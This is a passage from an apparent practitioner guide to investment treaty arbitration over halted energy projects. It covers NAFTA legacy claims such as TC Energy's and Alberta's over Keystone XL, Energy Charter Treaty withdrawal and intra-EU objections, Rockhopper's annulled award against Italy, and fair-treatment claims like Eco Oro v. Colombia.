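A later tribunal agreed with the majority. Access Business Group sought $2.7 billion from Mexico over a transfer of farmland to a local community in July 2022, two years after NAFTA ended. Particle.news' *ICSID Tribunal Tosses $2.7 Billion Access Business Claim Against Mexico* reports that the tribunal dismissed the case in November 2025 because the annex did not extend NAFTA's protections to measures taken after the treaty ended.

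All three governments now support the narrow reading, according to the United States Department of State's *The United States of America's Memorial on Its Preliminary Objections* (2024), filed in the Alberta case. Canada was slow to take that position, and at TC Energy's hearing it sent an observer but made no submission. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *TC Energy loses $15 billion NAFTA lawsuit against U.S*, written by a critic of these arbitrations, suggests that Ottawa did not want to undermine two Canadian claims over Keystone XL. Ruby River Capital's *Rejoinder on Jurisdiction* (2025), a pleading in a $588 million claim against Canada over liquefied natural gas, objects that Canada did not invoke the annex in that case until July 2024. It also argues that positions a state takes in litigation should not count as evidence of what a treaty means. That argument is fair, because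 each of the three states has to defend claims under the annex. Their agreement still makes it harder for a tribunal to find that they had shared a different intention.

### Westmoreland and the owner who had sold

An investor can also lose access to a tribunal by selling the investment, as happened to Westmoreland Coal Company in Canada. The American company bought several Canadian coal mines in 2014, including three in Alberta that supplied neighboring power stations. In 2015 Alberta announced that it would end emissions from coal-fired power by 2030. The next year it agreed to pay 1.36 billion Canadian dollars over 14 years to the Canadian owners of the six generating units that would otherwise have run past that date. According to ICSID's *Westmoreland Coal Company v. Government of Canada* (2024), the province based the payments on the plants' book value and paid Westmoreland nothing.

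Westmoreland did not have TC Energy's timing problem, because both its 2018 claim and the measures it complained of dated from when NAFTA was in force. But it went bankrupt and sold its mines, and a successor company, Westmoreland Mining Holdings, took over the claim. A tribunal dismissed that claim in January 2022. The case note *Westmoreland Mining Holdings LLC v. Government of Canada* explains that, under the tribunal's ruling, the investor who sues must be the one who held the investment when the state acted.

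The original company then filed again under Annex 14-C. It had been the investor at the right time but had since sold the mines. Canada objected that the company no longer had a legacy investment when the USMCA began, and that the claim was too late. The tribunal issued its award in December 2024, and UNCTAD records that it declined jurisdiction. So neither the original owner of the mines nor the company that took them over got a ruling on whether Alberta could pay the power stations but not their coal supplier.

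Before selling the asset, an owner in financial trouble after a halt should therefore settle who will keep the treaty claim. A contract can transfer the claim to the buyer under national law, but the buyer may still not qualify as the investor under the treaty.

### Alberta's claim and its missing US investment

The Alberta Petroleum Marketing Commission belongs to the provincial government. According to UNCTAD's *APMC v. United States*, it seeks 1.3 billion Canadian dollars (961 million US dollars) for the revocation of the Keystone XL permit, alleging discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation. Its claim has the same timing problem as TC Energy's, and the United States also denies that the commission had any investment to protect.

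This second objection depends on how Alberta financed the pipeline. The commission invested in a Canadian company set up for the project, temporarily funded an American one, and guaranteed a loan to TC Energy. During the case it accepted that the guarantee was not an investment for jurisdictional purposes. The United States Department of State argues that the Canadian company was an investment in Canada, which NAFTA did not oblige the United States to protect. The stake in the American company might have qualified, but the commission sold it a few weeks before the revocation, when TC Energy found other funding. The commission then took the money back to Canada. On the US account, it had nothing left in the United States except some companies it had used to hold the stake, which had no financial interest of their own.

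If these facts are right, the objection is strong, and it would defeat the claim even if the tribunal rejected the majority's reading in TC Energy's case. Alberta's better argument is that the two halves of a cross-border pipeline are worth little apart, so an American decision destroyed the value of money spent on either side of the border. But NAFTA protected investments in the territory of the state that acted, and a loss in Canada caused by an act in Washington does not obviously meet that test. A lender or guarantor of a halted project faces the same difficulty, because it may lose as much as the owner without holding anything that a treaty counts as an investment in the country that ordered the halt.

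Alberta has better evidence on the annex than the public. The published TC Energy award and dissent have many blacked-out passages about the negotiations. In June 2025 the tribunal in Alberta's case ordered the United States to hand over more documents and less redacted copies of the award and dissent, according to ICSID's *Alberta Petroleum Marketing Commission v United States of America* (2025). This tribunal has different members and need not follow the earlier award. ICSID announced a hearing on jurisdiction for September 2025, but no decision had followed by 1 July 2026, when Investor-State Law Guide's database entry, *Alberta Petroleum Marketing Commission v. United States of America*, listed the case as pending.

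### The sums claimed and the sums lost

TC Energy wrote off about 2.2 billion Canadian dollars on Keystone XL in early 2021. Its claim of 15 billion US dollars, which it never had to prove, was roughly nine times as large at the exchange rate UNCTAD uses for Alberta's claim. The write-off was net of tax and of money the company expected to recover under its contracts, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even so, such a wide gap suggests that most of the claim was for lost future profits, which tribunals treat with caution.

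Alberta's claim is much closer to its outlay. *TC Energy says its $15 bln claim for Keystone XL project thrown*, a Reuters report carried by XM, puts Alberta's investment at about 1.3 billion Canadian dollars, the same amount the province claims.

Some of that money may still contribute to a working pipeline. In April 2026 President Trump signed an order approving a new line to Montana and Wyoming that would use parts of Keystone XL already built in Canada, according to Narcity's *Trump boasts Keystone XL as trade talk win*. If the tribunal hearing Alberta's claim gets as far as assessing damages, the United States can argue that the province should deduct from its claim any value the old pipe regains.

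## Checking whether the treaty still protects the investor: the Energy Charter Treaty

NAFTA had no sunset clause to protect TC Energy, but the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT) has one that keeps a departing state bound for 20 years towards investments made before it left. An owner can therefore challenge a halt that comes long after the exit. However, the EU's highest court holds that the treaty never gave investors from one EU state a right to arbitrate against another.

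### What the treaty covers

The *Energy Charter Treaty* (1994) protects investments connected with exploring for, extracting, refining, producing, storing, transporting or selling energy. An investment can be any kind of asset that the investor owns or controls, even indirectly, so shares in a local company count. The host state must treat investments fairly and equitably and keep the obligations it entered into with an investor. If it expropriates an investment, it owes the investor the market value just before news of the expropriation affected the price.

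Under Article 26, an investor can start arbitration if talks have not settled the dispute within three months. It can use ICSID, the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce or a tribunal under United Nations rules. An investor that sues in the national courts first can lose access to arbitration. Declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty* show that Italy lets an investor switch to arbitration only before its courts have decided the case, while Poland generally rules out arbitration once the investor has sued there.

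### How the 20-year clause works

A withdrawal takes effect one year after the state gives notice, or on a later date specified in the notice. Article 47(3), the sunset clause, then keeps the treaty in force for another 20 years for investments made by that date.

Germany gave notice on 19 December 2022 that it would leave the treaty, and left on 20 December 2023. Suppose a Swiss company bought one German power station in 2021 and another in 2024, and Germany orders both to close in 2035. The company can bring a treaty claim for the first station, which the sunset clause protects until December 2043, but not for the second. If it had bought the second station in mid-2023, after the notice but before the exit, the treaty would cover both. The clause has no rule for money the owner spends on the older station after the exit. If the company installs a new boiler in 2026, Germany can argue that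 the treaty does not cover that part of the loss.

Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty at the start of 2016. More than nine years later, in September 2025, the British oil company Rockhopper resubmitted its claim over Italy's drilling ban, according to *Europe Must Address ISDS as a systemic barrier to a Just Transition*, a brief by the climate campaign group CAN Europe.

### Who has left and who remains

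| Party | Exit took effect | Sunset period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1 January 2016 | January 2036 |
| France | 8 December 2023 | December 2043 |
| Germany | 20 December 2023 | December 2043 |
| Poland | 29 December 2023 | December 2043 |
| Luxembourg | 17 June 2024 | June 2044 |
| Slovenia | 14 October 2024 | October 2044 |
| Portugal | 2 February 2025 | February 2045 |
| Spain | 17 April 2025 | April 2045 |
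| United Kingdom | April 2025 | April 2045 |
| Netherlands | 28 June 2025 | June 2045 |
| EU and Euratom | 28 June 2025 | June 2045 |
| Denmark | 4 September 2025 | September 2045 |
| Lithuania | August 2026 | August 2046 |

The Energy Charter Secretariat's *All News* (2026) reports that six more states gave notice of withdrawal in 2026: Iceland in March, Ireland in April, Romania in May, Bulgaria in August, Moldova in September and Sweden on 6 October. Each will leave a year after its notice, and until then new investments there still gain 20 years of protection.

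Twelve EU states had not given notice by then, among them Austria, Belgium, Finland and Greece. The European Commission wants them to leave, and in January 2026 it opened proceedings against the 16 EU states that were then still members. IISD's *European Commission Pressures Remaining EU Member States to Finalise ECT Withdrawal* (2026) reports the Commission's argument that foreign direct investment falls under the EU's exclusive powers and that a member state therefore needs EU permission to stay in the treaty. Members outside the EU include Japan, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The United States and Canada are only observers, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Members and Observers to the Energy Charter Conference*.

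The remaining members adopted a modernised text in December 2024. It lets a state exclude new fossil fuel investments from protection and phase out protection for existing ones. It also makes explicit that the arbitration article does not apply between EU states. The amendments enter into force only after three quarters of the members ratify them, and then bind only the states that have ratified them. Slovakia ratified in March 2026 and Croatia in September. *Unlocking the Investment Arbitration System to Phase Out Fossil Fuels* (Dupré and Kpenou, 2026) notes that withdrawals have largely overtaken the reform. Germany, France and Italy left before the new text was adopted, so claims against them under the sunset clause still rest on the old one.

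### The EU court's objection

In about 70 per cent of ECT arbitrations, an investor from one EU state has brought a claim against another EU state, according to Aceris Law. The Court of Justice of the European Union first ruled against this kind of arbitration in *Achmea* (2018), a dispute between a Dutch insurer and Slovakia under a treaty between the two countries.

The Court relied on two articles of the EU's founding treaties. In Article 344, member states promise not to take disputes about EU law to outside bodies. Article 267 keeps EU law uniform by letting national courts refer questions about it to the Court of Justice. An investment tribunal may have to interpret EU law, but it cannot refer a question because it is not a national court. National courts can review its award only on narrow grounds, so a mistake about EU law might never reach the Court of Justice. The Court concluded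 that member states could not agree among themselves to such arbitration.

*Achmea* left open whether the same applied to the ECT, which the EU had joined and which also has non-EU members. In *Komstroy* (2021), the Court held that it did, because the EU's membership makes the ECT part of EU law, so a tribunal applying the treaty is interpreting EU law. The Court added that a treaty with many parties can create duties between pairs of states, and that Article 26 does not apply between two EU states. Critics object that the Court did not need to decide this point, since the dispute was between a Ukrainian company and Moldova, both outside the EU.

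### Why most tribunals keep jurisdiction

The tribunal in Vattenfall's case against Germany had already taken the opposite view in August 2018. Article 26 covers a dispute between a member and "an Investor of another Contracting Party". Sweden and Germany were both contracting parties, and the text makes no exception for EU states. The drafters had discussed excluding disputes within the EU but left that clause out, although they did write an express exception for a treaty about Spitsbergen. The tribunal refused Germany's request to read Article 26 in the light of EU law, because the same words would then mean one thing for a Swedish investor and another for a Swiss one.

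It also relied on Article 16 of the ECT. When some members have another agreement on the same subject, Article 16 preserves whichever rule is more favourable to the investor, including any right to arbitrate. On this view, the EU treaties could not remove the investor's right to arbitrate even if they did conflict with Article 26.

In *Komstroy*, the Court of Justice answered the Vattenfall tribunal's point that *Achmea* had not dealt with the ECT, but not the tribunal's other points. The tribunal has the better argument on the wording of the ECT. That does not help an investor in an EU court, which must follow the Court of Justice whatever the ECT's drafters intended.

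Tribunals have occasionally sided with the EU and declined jurisdiction over intra-EU claims. The first case was *Green Power v. Spain* in June 2022, as IISD's *ECT tribunal upholds intra-EU treaty jurisdictional objection for the first time* reports. That arbitration had its legal seat in Stockholm, so Swedish law governed the procedure and Swedish courts could annul the award. EU law therefore carried more weight than in an ICSID case, which has no national seat. An ICSID tribunal later declined jurisdiction over an intra-EU claim too, though every earlier ICSID tribunal that faced the question had kept it, according to JD Supra's *A(nother) Turning Point for Intra-EU ECT Disputes?*. Most tribunals still keep jurisdiction. In an award that ICSID published in July 2026, a tribunal kept jurisdiction, by majority, over a claim by Irish and German wind investors against Germany, then unanimously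 rejected their demand for €353 million (Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors' 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026)).

### Challenging the arbitration in a German court

A state can also challenge the arbitration in the investor's home courts. The German energy companies RWE and Uniper brought ICSID claims over the Dutch coal ban in 2021. IISD's *European Energy Disputes Update* reported that the Netherlands asked German courts to review the legal basis of the claims. German procedural law lets a party ask a court whether an arbitration is admissible, but only before the tribunal is formed.

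On 27 July 2023 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held both arbitrations inadmissible. ICSID tribunals normally rule on their own jurisdiction, but the court reasoned that EU law takes priority over the ICSID Convention between EU states, and that after *Komstroy* there was no valid agreement to arbitrate. German courts would have to refuse to enforce any award, so it made sense to settle the question at the start.

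The rulings did not order the companies to stop, and they do not bind an ICSID tribunal. But they made clear that neither claimant could collect in Germany, and RWE later withdrew its claim. German companies now have to expect such an application whenever they bring an ICSID claim against another EU state.

### Switching off the sunset clause within the EU

EU states that leave the ECT would still face 20 years of claims under the sunset clause. To prevent such claims from each other's investors, the EU and every member state except Hungary signed an agreement on 18 February 2026. Without claiming to change the treaty, the text, annexed to the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025), declares that Article 26 "cannot and never could" support arbitration between an EU investor and an EU state, and that the sunset clause therefore cannot extend a right to it.

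The states presented this as interpretation so that they could apply it to past investments and pending cases. They also promised to tell any tribunal hearing an intra-EU claim about the agreement. They made an exception for closed cases, saying that nobody should challenge settlements or final awards that the state has already paid voluntarily. Germany's 2021 deal with Vattenfall appears to fall under this exception.

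Whether the agreement binds a tribunal is disputed. The EU states argue that the parties to a treaty have the right to say what it means. But that right belongs to all the parties, and Japan, Switzerland and the other non-EU members did not sign. Article 16 is also an obstacle because it covers later agreements as well as earlier ones. The EU answers that its own law takes priority between member states, but a tribunal would accept this only if it already accepted that EU law governs. According to Freshfields, a Singapore court held in January 2026 that two earlier declarations by EU states, from 2019 and 2024, had not modified the ECT.

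The new agreement is harder to dismiss than those declarations because it is a treaty that states must ratify. By July 2026 it was in force only for Germany and Sweden, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty*. A Swedish company suing Germany today would therefore face a stronger objection than Vattenfall did when it sued in 2012. A tribunal would find it harder to justify applying the agreement to a claim filed before it took effect, because the investor had already accepted the offer to arbitrate.

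Investors from outside the EU are unaffected. The Swiss company AET, which is suing Germany over the closure of a coal power station, can still rely on the sunset clause. CAN Europe wants the states that have left the treaty to negotiate an agreement with non-EU countries to end these claims as well.

### Enforcing the same award inside and outside the EU

The American energy company NextEra claimed against Spain through Dutch subsidiaries and won €290 million. The award is close to worthless within the EU, because EU courts must treat it as having no legal effect and Spain might break EU law by paying voluntarily. Wolters Kluwer's *The Next Battle Over Intra-EU Awards* describes an earlier case, *Micula v. Romania*, in which the European Commission treated payment of such an award as an unlawful state subsidy and the Court of Justice later upheld that position.

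American courts have taken a different view. A federal appeals court in Washington held in 2024 that US courts have jurisdiction to confirm awards of this kind, because US law gives foreign states no immunity in cases about enforcing arbitration. In September 2025 a judge there enforced two awards against Spain worth a combined €332.4 million, according to Law360's *NextEra Energy Global Holdings B.V., et al. v. Kingdom of Spain*. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Spain's Petition For Review Of Intra-EU Arbitration Cases*, 2026).

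Courts in other countries have ruled similarly. Freshfields reports that the UK Supreme Court confirmed in March 2026 that states give up their immunity from enforcement proceedings by joining the ICSID Convention. A Singapore court rejected Spain's claim to immunity over the NextEra award on similar grounds (Hanson, 2026, *Singapore Court Upholds €290M NextEra Award Against Spain*). The investor still has to find Spanish property that it can seize.

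Outside ICSID, whether an award survives can depend on the seat of the arbitration. Poland lost one ECT case to the energy trader Mercuria, but a Swedish appeal court annulled the award on EU law grounds. Wolters Kluwer's *2025 in Review* concludes that US courts are unlikely to enforce an award after such an annulment. Poland raised the same EU law objection to a £183 million award to British investors in a coal project. That arbitration had its seat in Singapore, and the court there upheld the award, according to Mondaq's *Singapore court upholds intra-EU ECT arbitration award, dismisses objections based on Komstroy*.

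### Four things to check before filing

1. **The investor's nationality.** The claimant must come from a state that is or was an ECT member. An American parent needs a subsidiary in one, but an EU subsidiary brings in the *Komstroy* objection if the claim is against an EU state. A Swiss or Japanese subsidiary avoids it. Article 17 lets the host state deny protection to a company that outsiders own or control if it has no substantial business where it is registered, so a letterbox company may not be enough.

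2. **The date of the investment.** Compare it with the date on which the host state's exit took effect, not the date of its notice. The investor's home state may have left too, and the sunset clause covers its investors abroad only for what they held at that exit. Owners should keep separate records of anything they spend afterwards.

3. **The seat of the arbitration.** An investor with an intra-EU claim should choose ICSID or a seat outside the EU, because a court in an EU country will probably annul the award.

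4. **The place of the state's assets.** If the state's only commercial property is inside the EU, an intra-EU award has little value except as pressure for a settlement. An investor that plans to sell its award to a specialist fund should also check whether the buyer could enforce it. An English court has ruled that ICSID awards cannot pass to a third party in this way, though an appeal is pending, according to Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review* (2026).

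## Proving expropriation: Rockhopper and Italy's offshore drilling ban

The British oil company Rockhopper overcame the jurisdictional objections that stop many investors. Italy had left the Energy Charter Treaty, but the treaty's sunset clause kept it bound, and the ICSID tribunal twice rejected Italy's objection under EU law. Rockhopper then had to prove that Italy had expropriated something by refusing to let it produce oil at Ombrina Mare, a field where it had never held a production licence.

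In August 2022 the tribunal ruled for Rockhopper and awarded it about €190 million. A committee annulled the award in June 2025 because of what one arbitrator had failed to disclose, and the two sides are now arbitrating the dispute again.

### An application between two bans

Italy licenses offshore oil in two stages. A company first gets an exploration permit and, if it finds oil, applies for a production concession. The Italian company that explored Ombrina Mare, an oil field in the Adriatic off the Abruzzo region, received its permit in 2005. It spent about €18 million on exploration and applied for a concession in December 2008.

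In 2010 Italy banned drilling near much of its coast, and the ban also covered pending applications. The economic development ministry thought that a company that had already found oil could legitimately expect a concession, but the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, advised in October 2011 that it had no right to one. In 2012 a new government extended the ban to all waters within 12 miles of the whole coast but exempted applications that had been pending in 2010, partly to avoid lawsuits from permit holders. It also raised the royalties on offshore production.

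Rockhopper bought the applicant and its parent company in August 2014 for about €36 million, according to ICSID's *Decision on Annulment* (2025). The project depended on the 2012 exemption, but the legal report Rockhopper commissioned before the purchase did not mention the exemption in connection with Ombrina Mare.

The project had already drawn protests in Abruzzo. Völkerrechtsblog reports that ten Italian regions asked in July 2015 for a referendum on applying the ban to pending applications, and that the government had parliament repeal the exemption that December to calm the conflict. The environment ministry had approved the project's environmental impact on 7 August 2015. The economic development ministry refused the concession on 29 January 2016, solely because the whole field lay inside the banned area, according to its stated reasons.

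### The right that Rockhopper already held

The tribunal found that in August 2015, five months before the refusal, Rockhopper had acquired a right to be granted the concession. It treated that right, rather than the pending application, as what Italy took.

This finding depended on Decree 484 of 1994. Under the decree, as quoted in IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation*, the economic development ministry "issues the decree for the award of the production concession" within 15 days of receiving the environmental approval. Rockhopper submitted the approval on 14 August 2015, so the concession was due by 29 August. On the tribunal's reading of Italian law, the ministry no longer had any choice but to formally grant it.

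The tribunal distinguished between a concession and the right to be granted one. Rockhopper had only the right, so it could not yet have produced any oil. But the Energy Charter Treaty protected that right too, because its definition of an investment includes rights conferred by law. Italy's refusal to grant the concession left Rockhopper with neither the right nor the concession, and the tribunal held that this immediate and complete loss was an expropriation.

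The tribunal called Italy's conduct a direct expropriation, an odd label because Italy had not acquired anything. Rockhopper had argued that a series of acts amounted to indirect expropriation, and its lawyer later suggested that "direct" might be a labelling error. The label did not affect the compensation because the treaty covers both kinds.

Italy also relied on the precautionary principle, which lets a government restrict an activity while the evidence of environmental harm is uncertain. The tribunal accepted that this could explain the years of delay, but held that Italy could no longer rely on the principle once its environment ministry had investigated the concerns and approved the project. A government that may want to stop a project on environmental grounds should therefore settle its policy before approving the project.

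### Why the tribunal left fair treatment aside

Both sides had argued mainly about fair and equitable treatment (FET). Rockhopper complained of a "roller-coaster ride" of changing rules and delays that had frustrated its legitimate expectations. The tribunal did not decide the FET claim, because the unlawful expropriation was enough to make Italy liable for full compensation.

Pierre-Marie Dupuy, the arbitrator Italy had appointed, joined the unanimous ruling on expropriation but wrote that he would have rejected a claim based on legitimate expectations. He pointed out that Italy had never promised Rockhopper a concession and that the company knew the exemption was precarious. In his view, Rockhopper gained an undeniable advantage because the tribunal did not have to decide that claim.

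Dupuy's two positions are consistent because the expropriation claim depended on what rights Italian law had given Rockhopper by August 2015, while the expectations claim depended on what Italy had led the company to believe when it invested in 2014. An investor that received no official assurance therefore has reason to study the licensing rules closely, because they may still have given it a right.

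### Whether an applicant has more than a hope

The main objection to the award is that a company without a licence has only a hope of getting one. If a refused application counts as expropriation, a state could owe compensation whenever it turns down a project. In 2011 the Council of State advised that finding oil under an exploration permit gave no right to produce it, which supports this objection.

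The tribunal accepted most of this. It considered Rockhopper an applicant hoping for a good result until August 2015, when the company had the environmental approval and the ministry had a legal duty to issue the concession. On this reasoning, if Italy had repealed the exemption in June 2015, Rockhopper would have lost a pending application but no right to a concession.

It is much more doubtful that Italian law left the ministry no choice. Italy argued that its environmental code had repealed Decree 484. Franco Terlizzese, a senior official at the economic development ministry, testified that the ministry had never granted a concession within 15 days of an environmental approval and had doubts about how much oil the field could produce. Italy's legal expert, Eugenio Picozza, said that a company facing delay could go to the administrative courts, but he conceded under questioning that the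 decree set a 15-day limit. The tribunal found that the decree was still in force. It also read the environmental approval as confirming that Rockhopper had met every requirement except supplying some further information.

The decree's wording helps Rockhopper because it requires the ministry to issue the concession, not merely to decide on the application. But a missed deadline does not usually entitle an applicant to approval. When the new law took effect, the ministry was also still reviewing Rockhopper's technical and financial capability, using documents the company had sent on 16 December. If that review could have ended in a refusal, the concession was not inevitable in August. Another tribunal could reasonably decide this point for Italy.

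IISD reports that Italy also argued that Rockhopper had never started extracting oil. This argument is weaker because the tribunal had found only that Italy took the right to a concession, not that it took a working business.

An applicant bringing a similar claim needs to prove that it had met every condition before the halt and identify the rule that removed the authority's discretion. If the authority could still lawfully refuse the application, the applicant is probably better off arguing that the state treated it unfairly.

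### Why a committee annulled the award

Italy applied for annulment in October 2022. Its main complaint concerned Charles Poncet, the Swiss lawyer Rockhopper had appointed as arbitrator. Italy had prosecuted him in the 1990s over his legal work after the collapse of Banco Ambrosiano, an Italian bank. A Milan court convicted him of fabricating evidence and of aiding and abetting perjury, and an appeal court upheld his two-year sentence. Italy's highest court annulled the convictions in 1999 because the time limit for prosecution had run out. Poncet denied the accusations and has no criminal record in Italy.

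ICSID's rules require arbitrators to disclose any circumstance that might lead a party to question their independent judgment. Poncet told the parties that his late mother had been Italian but did not mention the prosecution. He later said he could not see its relevance.

The annulment committee held that the omission had deprived Italy of its chance to challenge him, and that an objective observer could reasonably doubt his independence in a case against the state that had prosecuted him. It did not find that he was actually biased. Because of the presumption of innocence, it also refused to find that he lacked the "high moral character" that the ICSID Convention requires.

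On 2 June 2025 the committee annulled the whole award under Article 52(1)(a) of the Convention, which applies when a tribunal was not properly constituted. It rejected Italy's argument that the same facts also amounted to a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure under Article 52(1)(d).

Rockhopper argued that Italy had objected too late, since its own courts had convicted Poncet and newspapers had reported it. Italy replied that its lawyers had learned of the criminal case from an anonymous phone call in September 2022, a month after Italy lost the arbitration. The committee said the timing worried it, but it accepted Italy's account because arbitrators have a duty to disclose and a state's lawyers need not search criminal records to check on them.

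Italy had challenged Poncet over the same prosecution in another arbitration, *VC Holding v. Italy*, but his two fellow arbitrators there rejected the challenge. One of them, Klaus Reichert, had also presided over the Rockhopper tribunal. Rockhopper called their decision good evidence that Poncet had not been biased, but the committee answered that public confidence also depends on how an arbitrator's independence appears to outsiders.

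The result was hard on Rockhopper, whose lawyers had not known about the prosecution either. Even Italy's appointee had voted for the award, so it seems unlikely that Poncet alone decided the outcome. But the committee thought that the arbitrators might have compromised in private, and that one unsuitable member taints the whole proceeding even if they had not. Claimants should therefore ask their own candidates about any past dispute with the state, however old, before appointing them.

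### What the annulment left undecided

The committee did not say whether the tribunal had decided the case correctly. It did not rule on Italy's objections to the intra-EU arbitration and the calculation of damages, or on its complaint that the tribunal had found a direct expropriation that neither side had argued. Like the dismissal of TC Energy's claim, the annulment therefore gives governments no precedent on the merits. Investors can still point to the reasoning of the 2022 award, but the award itself no longer has legal force.

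The ICSID Convention lets either side submit a dispute to a new tribunal after an annulment, and Rockhopper did so in September 2025. Meg Kinnear, a former Secretary-General of ICSID, chairs the new tribunal, according to IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission*.

Rockhopper can now argue from the start of the new case that Decree 484 gave it a right to the concession, and Italy can prepare a full answer. The FET claim is also open again. Italy may repeat its objection under EU law, but the United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020. The new tribunal may have to decide whether to treat Rockhopper as an EU company, as it was when Italy refused the concession, or as a non-EU company, as it was when it filed the new claim.

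IISD expects the outcome to be a key indicator of how tribunals treat bans on oil and gas extraction, and warns that a ruling against Italy could expose other states to substantial liability for similar measures. That exposure would depend on the tribunal's reasoning. If the new tribunal again relies on a 15-day deadline in an Italian decree, its ruling will matter little to states whose laws let them refuse a concession until the last step. Governments would worry more if it found that repealing the exemption was itself unfair, because many of them exempt pending applications when they introduce a ban.

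### Selling and insuring an award

Rockhopper had limited its risk before the committee ruled by selling part of the award's expected proceeds. It completed the sale in June 2024, two months after the annulment hearing, and received a first payment of €19 million, according to Rockhopper Exploration's *Half-Year Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). AJ Bell's *Rockhopper Exploration swings to loss after 2025 arbitration blow* reports that the annulment cost Rockhopper a further €65 million under the same deal. The two payments together would have been less than half of the award, so Rockhopper had accepted a large discount to get some money early.

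Rockhopper also bought insurance against annulment in October 2024. The policy paid €31 million, which the company had received in full by the end of August 2025, according to KeyFacts Energy. Rockhopper might have to repay insurers if it recovers money in the new arbitration, and it recorded a liability of $21.6 million for this, according to AJ Bell.

The sale and the insurance brought Rockhopper €50 million before costs and any repayment, although the award no longer exists. That is more than the €36 million it paid for the companies in 2014. A new funder is paying for the second arbitration, so Rockhopper risks little of its own money.

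IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) describes insurance of this kind as a growing practice among investors. Such insurance weakens the common state tactic of contesting an award until the claimant needs money badly enough to settle cheaply. Rockhopper is not that short of money. Rockhopper Exploration's *Full Year Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) report that the company had funding for the first phase of Sea Lion, its main oil project near the Falkland Islands, so Italy would find it hard to get a cheap settlement through delay alone.

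## Proving unfair treatment: legitimate expectations

The tribunal that ruled for Rockhopper in 2022 did not decide the company's claim for breach of fair and equitable treatment (FET). Investors who cannot prove an expropriation have to rely on an FET claim, which in halt cases often depends on what the state had led them to expect.

### What the investor has to prove

Tribunals word the test differently, but a claimant usually has to prove four things. First, the state gave an assurance or at least maintained a settled legal framework. Second, the investor relied on it when deciding to invest, so a promise can support a claim only for spending that came after it. Third, the expectation was reasonable for a careful investor who knew the country and the industry. Fourth, the state reversed its position and defeated the expectation.

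TC Energy would have struggled to show that its expectations were reasonable, because its permit let the president revoke it at any time. It also matters when a company invested. In Germany, the constitutional court protected only money spent on the reactors between parliament's vote and the moratorium.

### How specific the assurance must be

The broadest standard comes from *Tecmed v. Mexico*, the case about Mexico's refusal to renew a landfill's permit. In their 2003 award, the arbitrators wrote that a foreign investor expects the state to act consistently, without ambiguity and with total transparency. Hardly any government could meet this standard if tribunals applied it literally. Tecmed's own complaint was narrower. The company had agreed to move the landfill to another site and expected to keep the old one open until the move.

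In *Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006), the tribunal warned that such wording, taken literally, would impose unrealistic duties on states. It weighed the investor's reasonable expectations against the state's legitimate interest in regulating. Saluka held shares in a large Czech bank that was failing because of bad debts. The government had rescued the bank's competitors, in which the state held large stakes, but not the bank itself. The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim but found a breach of FET, largely because the state had no good reason for treating the banks differently.

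Other tribunals require a specific commitment. *Parkerings v. Lithuania* (2007) concerned a Norwegian company's parking contract with the city of Vilnius. The tribunal held that a state may change its laws unless it has agreed not to, for example in a stabilisation clause, a contract term that shields an investor from later changes in the law. In *Glamis Gold v. United States* (2009), a claim over California's rules for open-pit mines, the tribunal looked for a "quasi-contractual" relationship in which the state had made specific promises to attract the investment.

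The claims over Spain's renewable energy subsidies show how much this choice matters. Spain offered solar plants generous prices under a 2007 decree, then replaced the whole system in 2013 and 2014. Antin, an infrastructure investor, owned part of two plants in the Andasol complex near Granada. Its tribunal found that Spain had breached FET. *The Rockhopper Annulment*, in the Cambridge International Law Journal, attributes that result to regulatory inconsistency and frustrated expectations. A group of German companies led by Stadtwerke München had invested in a third Andasol plant. A majority of its tribunal dismissed the claim, reasoning that a careful investor would have known Spain could change the subsidies. An investor cannot know in advance which approach its arbitrators will take, so it should ask for a written commitment before investing.

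### A gold mine in a protected wetland

*Eco Oro v. Colombia* resembles a halt more closely than the Spanish cases do because the investor could not go ahead at all. According to IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021), the Canadian company obtained a permit for the Angostura gold and silver deposits in 1994 and signed a concession contract in February 2007, but it still needed an environmental licence to mine.

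Part of the concession lay in the Santurbán páramo, a high mountain wetland that stores water and releases it to the land below. A 1997 law required the government to acquire and protect such areas, but the government had not drawn the páramo's boundary when it granted the concession.

Colombia later banned mining in páramos without settling where the ban applied. ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction, Liability and Directions on Quantum* (2021) records that in December 2014 the environment ministry published a boundary that put about half of the concession in a preservation zone. A month later the mining agency lifted its suspension of work across the whole concession. On 8 February 2016 President Santos urged the company to apply for its environmental licence as soon as possible, and the same day the Constitutional Court announced that it had struck down an exemption for existing mining rights.

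In 2017 the court annulled the 2014 boundary as well and gave the ministry a year to draw a new one. The environment minister said no mine near the páramo could get a licence until that was done. The mining agency still refused to extend Eco Oro's deadline for submitting its construction plan, although the government was seeking eight more months for its own work on the boundary. The government had not finished that work when the tribunal ruled in September 2021.

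### Why the majority found a breach

Eco Oro claimed 696 million US dollars. The tribunal rejected its expropriation claim by two votes to one, then found by a different majority that Colombia had breached the trade agreement's clause on fair treatment. Only the tribunal's president, Juliet Blanch, was in both majorities.

The clause guaranteed only the minimum standard of treatment in customary international law, the basic protection that every state owes to foreigners. The tribunal therefore asked first whether Colombia had defeated a legitimate expectation, failed to provide a stable and transparent environment or acted in bad faith. It then asked whether any such conduct was bad enough to be unacceptable internationally, for example because it was grossly unfair or manifestly arbitrary.

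The majority held that Eco Oro could legitimately expect to mine the entire concession, to receive compensation if the state expropriated its rights, and to have a predictable framework for its business. It based these expectations on the concession itself and on repeated official encouragement. It considered the refusal to extend the company's deadline grossly unfair, and said that Colombia's wavering over the boundary had harmed the company without serving any apparent legitimate purpose.

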